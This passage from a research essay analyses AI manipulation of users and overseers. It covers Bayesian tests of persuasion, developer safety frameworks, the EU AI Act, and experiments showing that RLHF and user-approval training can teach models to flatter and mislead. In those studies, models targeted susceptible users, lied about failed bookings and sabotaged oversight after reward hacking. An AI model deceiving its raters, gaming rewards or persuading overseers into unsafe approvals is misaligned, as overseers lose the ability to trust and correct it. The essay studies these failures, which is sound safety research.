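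The smoking case can be changed so that these come apart. The woman quits in every version below.

| What the adviser does | Hidden influence? | Process harm? | Outcome harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true figure and its source | No | No | Unlikely |
| Gives the true figure, but hides that a patch company pays for it | Yes | Arguably, because it conceals a conflict of interest | Unlikely |
| Waits until her messages show panic, then gives the true figure | Yes, unless she knows about the timing | Yes | Possible, if her anxiety gets worse |
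| Says that smoking kills 90% of smokers | Yes, because she doesn't know the figure is false | Yes | Unlikely |

A rule based only on outcomes would give little reason to object to the invented figure. El-Sayed and colleagues would count it as fearmongering, which means exaggerating or inventing dangers. They accept the common view that manipulation is wrong in itself but that other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Someone could therefore believe that the lie wronged the woman but was still worth telling.

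They recommend that developers pay more attention to process harm, because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is underweight. A developer can't foresee every such case, but it can check whether a model invents figures.

They admit that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about his body. Mental shortcuts are another difficulty. Most people who follow a doctor's advice use a shortcut by trusting the doctor instead of reading the studies, yet nobody thinks that every doctor exploits them.

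They add the qualification that rational persuasion has to suit its audience. They describe an argument in technical language that the listener can't understand as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion, even if the argument is sound. This matters a great deal for superalignment because a system much more capable than its overseers might often have correct reasons that no overseer can follow. If it presents the full argument and the overseers accept it because it looks impressive, it has manipulated them by this standard, even though it was right.

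### Whether persuasion tracks the truth

A developer who relies on an overseer's verdict needs to know whether the overseer would have believed the model if it had been wrong. This suggests testing whole systems on claims the testers already know to be true or false. The AI argues for each claim, and the testers compare how often it persuades people of the true claims and of the false ones.

Suppose a model argues to reviewers that each of 200 programs is safe, when only 100 are. If it convinces them about 60 of the safe programs and 60 of the unsafe ones, its arguments haven't helped them identify safe programs, because half of the programs they accept are safe, the same proportion they would expect from choosing at random. If it convinces them about 60 of the safe programs but only 20 of the unsafe ones, 75% of the programs they accept are safe.

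In general, with p for the probability that a claim is true before anyone argues for it:

P(true, given that the AI persuaded someone) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here a is the chance that the AI persuades people when the claim is true, and b the chance when it is false. What matters is the ratio of a to b. Starting from 50%, it gives these results:

| Persuades when true | Persuades when false | Probability that the claim is true |
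|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

The last two systems are equally good at persuading people of true claims, but an overseer could rely heavily on one and hardly at all on the other. So a high rate of persuasion doesn't prove manipulation, but a system that becomes more persuasive can make its overseers' agreement almost worthless.

People often judge influence by its form instead. A calm twenty-minute conversation seems acceptable, while keeping someone awake for twenty days and repeating the same message does not. This rule is reasonable for human persuaders, because they can't make people believe just anything in twenty calm minutes. If an AI system could do that, the conversation might contain nothing that looks manipulative, yet the person's agreement would carry no information. A definition that lists forbidden techniques could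 miss this case, but comparing a and b would catch it.

The test also distinguishes the smoker's case from the passenger's. An adviser passes if it raises the alarm mainly about real dangers, and fails if it can frighten people equally well about smoking and about flying. If it fails, the smoker was lucky that it chose to talk about cigarettes.

A good ratio does not guarantee safety. Suppose a reviewer has reason to think that 90% of programs are safe, and the model persuades her to accept 60% of the safe programs and 20% of the unsafe ones. A program she accepts is then about 96% likely to be safe. But she still accepts one in five unsafe programs, which is far too many if a single one can do serious damage.

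Averages can also hide results on the claims that matter most. Suppose a model argues for 100 false claims, ten of which are that the model itself is safe. It convinces people of all ten, but of only ten of the other 90. If it also always convinces people when it really is safe, their belief is no evidence that it is safe, even though the overall rate of 20% looks good. Testers would have to separately measure the subjects on which a system might have a reason to mislead.

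The test ignores autonomy. An adviser that invented shocking statistics, but only to support true conclusions, would get an excellent score, and the people who believed it would mostly reach correct conclusions. But it would have lied to them, which Susser et al. and El-Sayed et al. would both call manipulation.

The test also doesn't help much with values. The woman might know exactly how dangerous smoking is and still prefer to smoke. Whether she should quit depends partly on what she cares about, and even if there is a correct answer, no tester has it. The same goes for a board deciding how much risk to accept in order to release a model early. The test can show whether an AI adviser gave the board an accurate idea of the risk, but not whether the adviser should have changed how much risk the board was willing to take.

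Finally, this test needs known answers, as do the oversight tests that Bowkis and colleagues propose, so nobody can run it directly on the work of a system that knows more than any expert.

### Developers' thresholds

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework that September. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets a critical capability level for it, which is a level at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches this level if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

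Google's threshold concerns the size of the effect and the harm that follows. It includes the word "manipulative", but Google doesn't define which methods are manipulative, so the threshold is little help in deciding whether a particular argument is legitimate. An AI adviser that talked millions of people into quitting smoking wouldn't reach it, whatever methods it used, because it would do no severe harm.

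Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) now measures how effectively its models manipulate people and how readily they try. Google recommends securing models that reach the level against theft by insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It argues against costlier protection because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

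The framework places the manipulation level under misuse, where the danger is a person using the model against others. For misuse, Google requires safeguards on a model's use only before releasing it outside the company. But superalignment depends on the judgement of raters and safety researchers, who often work with a model before that release.

A separate part of the framework covers misaligned models, including those used inside Google. It applies once a model is stealthy enough, and understands its own situation well enough, that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. This part could apply to a model that secretly misled its reviewers. It is less clear that the framework would cover a model that openly argued its reviewers into a bad decision, since that requires persuasive skill more than stealth.

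OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The beta version of the framework had tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

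The new version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
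- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, doesn't specify which criterion persuasion fails. The last is a likely candidate, because propaganda usually works gradually and people can answer it. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its rules for model behavior), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

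Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Persuasion was also missing from OpenAI's list of research categories for dangers that don't yet meet its criteria.

The decision makes more sense for political propaganda than for oversight. The measures OpenAI listed mostly concern customers who use its models to influence the public. If a model persuades a reviewer to approve an unsafe system, the persuasion itself harms no one, and the severe harm comes later, perhaps as a cyberattack. Persuasion is then one way a tracked risk gets past the safeguards.

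OpenAI's framework covers part of this. Its research category "Undermining Safeguards" includes deceiving people and colluding with the AI systems that are supposed to oversee a model. Another research category, on long-range autonomy, mentions tricking people as a step in a larger operation. A model that persuades its overseers through open argument fits neither category well, and it doesn't fit Google's framework well either.

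### European rules

The EU's AI Act goes further than the companies' frameworks by banning some manipulative systems outright. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) and has applied since February 2025. El-Sayed and colleagues quote a draft from 2023, and the adopted text keeps its main conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
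3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person, to another person or to a group.

The ban therefore applies only when both the process and the outcome are bad. The adviser that gives the smoker a true figure is clearly legal. The one that tells her smoking kills 90% of smokers is probably legal too, even though it deceives her and changes her decision, because quitting does her no significant harm. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will find this too permissive. But the ban also covers harm to other people, so in principle it could apply to a system that manipulates one person into a decision that injures many.

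The word "purposefully" is hard to apply to AI systems that learn to manipulate without anyone planning it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was still a draft, suggests reading it as referring to the system's own intent, in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Under that reading, a systematic pattern of manipulation that serves some objective would count even if no employee wanted it, but an isolated, chance manipulative answer wouldn't. Courts may read the word differently.

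Proving a violation could also be difficult. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, but Carroll and colleagues describe a legal argument that this test makes little sense for personalised advertising, which a company can aim at one person at a particular time of day. The company may also produce too many versions to monitor them all or recover them later. Conversations with a chatbot vary even more, and a manipulative effect may build up over weeks without any single message looking illegal.

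The EU also published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. For the most capable models, signatories have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, along with the risks of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This applies even if a developer's own framework no longer tracks persuasion.

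## How training on human approval can reward influence over people

A model can learn to influence its raters even if it doesn't have that goal and its developers don't want it to. RLHF reinforces any behaviour that raises ratings, including behaviour that makes raters easier to satisfy.

### How a less accurate method can win

Suppose a developer compares two ways of answering difficult questions:

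| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers that raters approve | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 30% | 70% |
| Overall approval | 72% | 85% |

Overall approval depends on three numbers:

approval = q·a + (1 − q)·b

Here q is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that raters approve, and b is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Method A's approval rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72, and Method B's is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.85. Training therefore favors B, although B is wrong more often. Raters approve 9 wrong answers out of every 100 from A and 28 out of every 100 from B.

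The methods could differ mostly in tone. Perhaps A admits when it is unsure, while B always sounds certain and adds a quotation. To match B's approval without becoming more convincing, A would have to answer about 92% of questions correctly. That accuracy may be far beyond the model on hard questions, but it can sound certain without knowing anything more.

A model can learn to sound certain without understanding why raters prefer it. If some of its answers happen to sound more certain and raters approve those more often, the next round of training starts with a model that sounds more certain on average.

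Some changes that make answers more convincing are welcome. A clear explanation helps raters recognise right answers and spot the mistakes in wrong ones, so it raises a and lowers b. A confident tone may raise both. The developer sees only the total and would need to know the right answers to calculate a and b separately.

B's advantage also depends on the raters. If they approved fewer than 37.5% of B's wrong answers, A would get more approval. If the developer can find better raters, using them would solve the problem in this example.

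### Why training rewards agreement

Sycophancy is a familiar case of the same problem. When a user states a false belief, the model can correct it or agree. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters chose sycophantic answers over correct ones at significant rates. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to reward agreement.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. They start with a base model, which sometimes agrees with the false belief and sometimes corrects it. Training then moves the model towards answers with higher rewards while penalising it for moving too far from the base model. In the ideal case, the change in how often it agrees is:

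change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is r, and β measures how strongly training optimizes for it. Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers, which is positive when agreement and high rewards tend to occur together. Z is the average of e^(βr). So the model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing answers are overrepresented among those with high rewards.

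Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief half the time, and the reward model always scores agreement one point higher than correction. With β = 1, training raises agreement from 50% to 73%. With β = 2, it reaches 88%. If the base model agrees only 2% of the time, the same two settings raise agreement to 5% and 13%. A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs is therefore harder to make sycophantic, but a large enough β can still do it.

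Shapira and colleagues show that training can favour agreement even when corrections score better on average, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the better average as β increases. A developer can get a similar effect without training the model by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. In the paper's experiments, the reward favoured agreement on a substantial share of prompts, and this bias predicted whether a model would become more or less sycophantic.

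*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because comparing two answers doesn't distinguish a better answer from a more agreeable one. I agree that more ratings of the same kind won't help. If the raters share a bias, the reward model will learn it more reliably from a million ratings than from a thousand. But the argument is overstated if it means that comparisons always favour flattery. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the outcome depends on what raters prefer, and raters who reliably chose corrections would train a model to correct people.

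### When the system can change what people want

In the discussion so far, the raters' preferences have been fixed, and the model has learned to satisfy them. A system that talks to people for weeks can also change their preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to include this influence.

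The standard model is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues' version, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world.
- **Θ**, the possible cognitive states of the person. Each one, written θ, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions.
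- **A**, the system's possible actions.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)**, the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

The important change is that T lets an action alter the person as well as the world. Two versions of the same person can then score the same action differently, so someone has to decide which version's score to use.

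In one of their examples, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system stops, he returns to his original state. Write rₜ(θ) for the score that Bob would give step t in cognitive state θ, and count doing nothing as zero. Three steps of conspiracy theories then get these totals:

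| Whose preferences count | Objective | Total for three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step | Σ rₜ(θₜ) | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob at the end | Σ rₜ(θ_H) | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |
| Bob at the beginning | Σ rₜ(θ₀) | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

A system scored by Bob's current preferences at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later scores more than make up for the first. Scoring by current preferences seems respectful, since Bob is the one living through each moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since they count each click when the user makes it.

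Scoring the system by people's final preferences gives it even more freedom. The system is rewarded for converting Bob after a single step, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary RLHF for chatbots, in which a rater reads the answers and then decides which is better. By this standard, the misleading briefing that led directors to cut their safety tests short would earn a high score.

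Optimizing for Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believes them, the system will keep showing them to him and try to win him back if he loses interest. The same objective could make a therapy chatbot encourage the unhealthy habits of thought a patient started with. Retraining it later might not help, because by then the patient may sincerely ask for more of the same.

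Scoring a system by people's initial preferences can still reward it for changing those people. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he scores every step at −10.

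Another possible fix is to limit how far ahead the system plans, but this removes some reasons to influence people and adds others. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob under the first objective. But it has a reason to show people clickbait, which gets a click now and reduces trust later. Planning further ahead would discourage that.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the preferences that a person would have developed without the AI, which rules out helping people improve beyond that. Another uses the supposedly right preferences, so somebody has to choose them. The most cautious allows an action plan only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves nothing the system can do. Each of the eight either allows influence that people might object to or can be too cautious to be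 useful.

These small invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the system knows people's preferences perfectly, which makes the result more worrying because better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. The numbers alone don't determine whether the influence is bad. Suppose Bob hates running, a coach persuades him to start, and he comes to love it. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy theory example. Most people would approve of the coach, but that judgement has to come from outside the model.

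### Raters misled after RLHF

The first large experiment on whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people dates from 2024. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, took models with about 7 billion parameters, small even then, and compared people's ratings of their answers before and after RLHF. They did this for two tasks with known right answers:

1. In the reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments).
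2. In the programming task, the model had to write a program. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write their own tests.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they saw that evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so they based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

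The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved of them more:

| | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but the programs were harder to judge. They had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which even some faulty programs passed. On the reading task, the models had invented evidence before RLHF too, but it was more convincing afterwards. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

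In the earlier formula, q hardly changed and b rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. This looked like strong evidence that ordinary RLHF produces something like Method B, but it became much weaker when Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code, as they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Carroll also led the work on changing preferences, and the three don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They had planned to extend the experiment when they noticed that the model they were training answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

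They found that the code cut each passage down to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the passage at all, so they couldn't recognise a right answer. Training could therefore reward little except sounding plausible.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward with the full passages. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original study. When they kept Llama 3.1 but removed the information again, the model learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. So the missing passages explain most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model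 or prompt also seems to matter.

The critique has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three models. For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't test this. Wen and colleagues told them that the reward model's limited information was intentional, because human evaluators also have limited information.

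People did accept more wrong answers after this training, but the critique changes what that result is evidence of. The experiment shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the information needed to find the truth. It shows much less about ordinary RLHF, where developers try to provide that information. Neither version covers the case that matters most for superalignment, in which the model has the right answer and the judge can't check it. True answers might still be easier for a capable model to defend, but the reward wouldn't require the model to give them.

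### Models that target susceptible users

Paid raters usually reveal little about themselves to a model, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal much more. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a model trained to win users' approval would use this information.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process until approval stopped rising. They used four situations:

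- People who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, discussed it with a therapy chatbot. The model learned to encourage them.
- People asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed. The model learned to say that it had worked.
- People asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- People asked political questions that gave away their own views. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

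This took only a few rounds of training. But at first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy users so that only 2% would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

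Such a small group can matter because the model can treat users differently. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users reward encouragement to take drugs and the other 980 punish it. Encouraging everyone would lose far more approval than it gained, but the model can encourage only the 20 and gain their approval without losing any from the rest. A test that draws ten users at random would include any of the 20 less than a fifth of the time.

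Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after training, and they showed no change at all when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding standard safety data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each training round. This often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned a form of influence that is harder to notice. It talked people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

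When the model wrote out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". They don't conclude that the model intended to manipulate anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. No real users took part in the experiment. For the therapy task, the researchers described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify, but the model also learned to target them when the researchers left this out of the description. The experiment shows that a model can find a small susceptible group if one exists and the conversation reveals who belongs to it, but not how many real users would reward this kind of advice.

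### Approval from real users

Two companies have since reported what happened when they trained on feedback from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, which they did for about one message in a thousand. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and used it, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

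The experiment compared three versions that differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Users talked to one version without choosing which, and each version answered at least a million prompts. A small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and a larger one by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to exploit this by saying goodbye more often. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of these messages ended with "Sending Love!"

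The experiment is unusually clear evidence for the mechanism because the three versions differed only in the weight on approval, though saying goodbye too often hardly counts as manipulation. Approval from real people rose while other measures of quality fell. Companies also have a commercial reason to use such signals. At Meta, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later, although this correlation doesn't show that the hearts or the chatbot's tone caused them to keep using it.

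OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

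The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none measured sycophancy. The company also let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns.

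User approval had shaped the model in training and then helped convince OpenAI to release it. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts those ratings, whether or not its advice is good, so the test users' ratings weren't independent evidence. The expert testers' judgment was more independent, but OpenAI decided against it.

This account comes from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment. The company didn't publish figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, or isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the other changes. The case is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than Meta's experiment, but better evidence that an experienced company can miss the problem. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the model.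 Those commitments make this particular failure harder to repeat, but tests can cover only behaviour that somebody has thought to look for.

### Whether better feedback removes the incentive

Developers can improve the raters, train models to be honest, or avoid human ratings where a machine can check the result. The experiments give some idea of how much these approaches can help.

Better raters lower b, the share of wrong answers that get approved. If raters accepted only 5% of wrong answers from both methods in the opening example, A would score 64.5% and B 59%. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) found a similar advantage for stronger judges. Models trained against a small AI judge learned to score well with long, repetitive and overly polite answers. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in the training. The researchers could block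 some of the tricks, but one attempt, a reward based on length, led to new ones.

That comparison favours the stronger judge, because the models had never trained against it and might have found different tricks if they had. Asking raters for reasons as well as verdicts doesn't remove the problem either. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model earned points for matching people's criticisms. It first learned to list far too many criticisms. After the researchers changed the scoring, it learned to repeat the same ones.

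The value of b depends on how good the rater is compared with the system. An expert with enough time can often catch most of a current chatbot's mistakes, but nobody knows how low b would be for a system that knows more than any expert.

Honesty training is meant to change the model's habits directly, and there is some evidence that it can work. The AI agents in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study found training methods that reduced both sycophancy and deception on tests the agents hadn't seen. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward when an answer agrees with the user, by just enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. This penalty doesn't remove existing sycophancy or address other kinds of influence.

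Honesty is also hard to reward without a way to judge it. A model that learned to predict what people believe, like the human simulator in the diamond example, would pass this training. Honesty training therefore also relies on the hope that a model trained to avoid lies people can detect will generalize to avoiding lies they can't.

Verifiable rewards go further by removing human opinion from the score. A program is scored by whether it passes its tests, and a proof by whether a proof checker accepts it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in one version of their experiment, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This is the best evidence that the approval signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes the problem.

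An automatic check still has to measure the right thing. Wen and colleagues' programming reward was also automatic, but it used only two simple tests, and the model learned to write programs that passed them without working. Hidden tests catch most such programs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of cheating, found that some programs passed even the hidden tests without solving the problem, though this was rare when the problem was clearly stated.

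A model that learns to cheat on tests can also become more deceptive toward people. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, one of which had learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. As reinforcement learning went on, that version became more deceptive about its tools and more likely to sabotage oversight, while the ordinary version became less likely to do either. A flawed automatic check can therefore teach a model to deceive even if the model never had to convince a person to get its reward.

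The case for verifiable rewards is strong in mathematics and much of programming, where developers can repair a check when they find a flaw. But no program can score a model's advice on whether a company should delay a release or whether someone should leave their job, so developers still need people, or models trained to imitate them, to rate it. Training can therefore give the same model excellent incentives when it writes code and poor ones when it advises the person who has to approve the code.

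## How AI persuaders compare with people in experiments

A model with an incentive to influence people is a bigger problem if it is persuasive. Researchers have tested how persuasive models are by having them argue with thousands of paid participants, and some have compared the models with people arguing the same case. In studies up to mid-2025, AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. In experiments that ended in May 2026, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in typed conversations.

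### Measuring a change of mind

In many of these experiments, participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "The UK should raise the state pension age", on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some of them to talk with a persuader who argues for the statement, and the others, the control group, to talk about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

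Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The people who talked to the persuader end at 53, and the control group ends at 41:

persuasive effect = (53 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 12 percentage points

Researchers include a control group because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. Some people misread the question the first time, and others keep thinking about it. Researchers assign participants at random because people who choose to discuss pensions with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

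Researchers compare AI with people by adding a group that talks to human persuaders. If the humans' effect is 7 points and the AI's is 12, the AI's effect is 5 points larger.

An effect of 12 points on this scale is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. It could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 48 and the rest didn't move at all. The difference would matter a lot to a company that relies on a few reviewers to approve a model. The scale also measures what people say they think, which may change without changing what they do.

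It also cannot show whether the persuader led people towards the truth, because a question such as whether Britain should raise its pension age has no agreed answer to check against.

### Debaters, canvassers and ordinary people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with the most expert human persuaders they could recruit. The researchers, who work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants and 295 human persuaders. The researchers published their analysis plans before collecting the data.

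Three of the experiments covered ten British policy questions, each worded to include a drawback. One was whether the UK should keep the monarchy even if this costs taxpayers money and leaves the country with an unelected head of state. Participants exchanged typed messages with a partner for 2 to 10 turns, and half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person. In the control group, an AI chatted about a non-political topic.

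The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All had instructions to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research. They faced four kinds of human persuader:

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | AI's lead, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Came from Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants | 8.2 |
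| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Had competed at world championships; researched the issues and practised beforehand | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Had held about 10,000 conversations each (median); got the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 points compared with the control group. The AI's effect in that experiment was therefore about 13 points, nearly twice as large. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes, and the experts could win £1,000 bonuses, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

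There were only 19 canvassers, and each held many conversations. If Hackenburg and colleagues had treated every conversation as an independent test, one unusually good or bad canvasser could have distorted the result. They instead estimated the effects with this model:

rating afterwards ~ rating before + issue + type of persuader + number of earlier conversations + individual persuader + individual participant

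The terms for individuals account for differences in how persuasive each persuader is and how easily each participant is persuaded. The term for the type of persuader gives the difference between, say, debaters and AI among participants who started with the same rating on the same issue.

Dropouts could also have distorted the results. In the first two experiments, about 5% and 4% of participants left after meeting their partner, and those talking to humans left more often. If the human persuaders had mostly lost people they were about to convince, the results would exaggerate the AI's lead. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under the least favourable assumptions about the missing people, and the AI was still more persuasive. They also found no sign that the human persuaders got tired.

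The debaters had one disadvantage in the first experiment. Each had held about five practice conversations with real participants, but nobody had told them how persuasive they had been. They still lost in the second experiment, after getting a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at important moments.

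### A limit on length and speed

The debaters wrote about 51 words per message and took about 92 seconds to reply. A language model can write several paragraphs in a fraction of that time, so in the second experiment Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an AI limited to the debaters' message length and reply speed.

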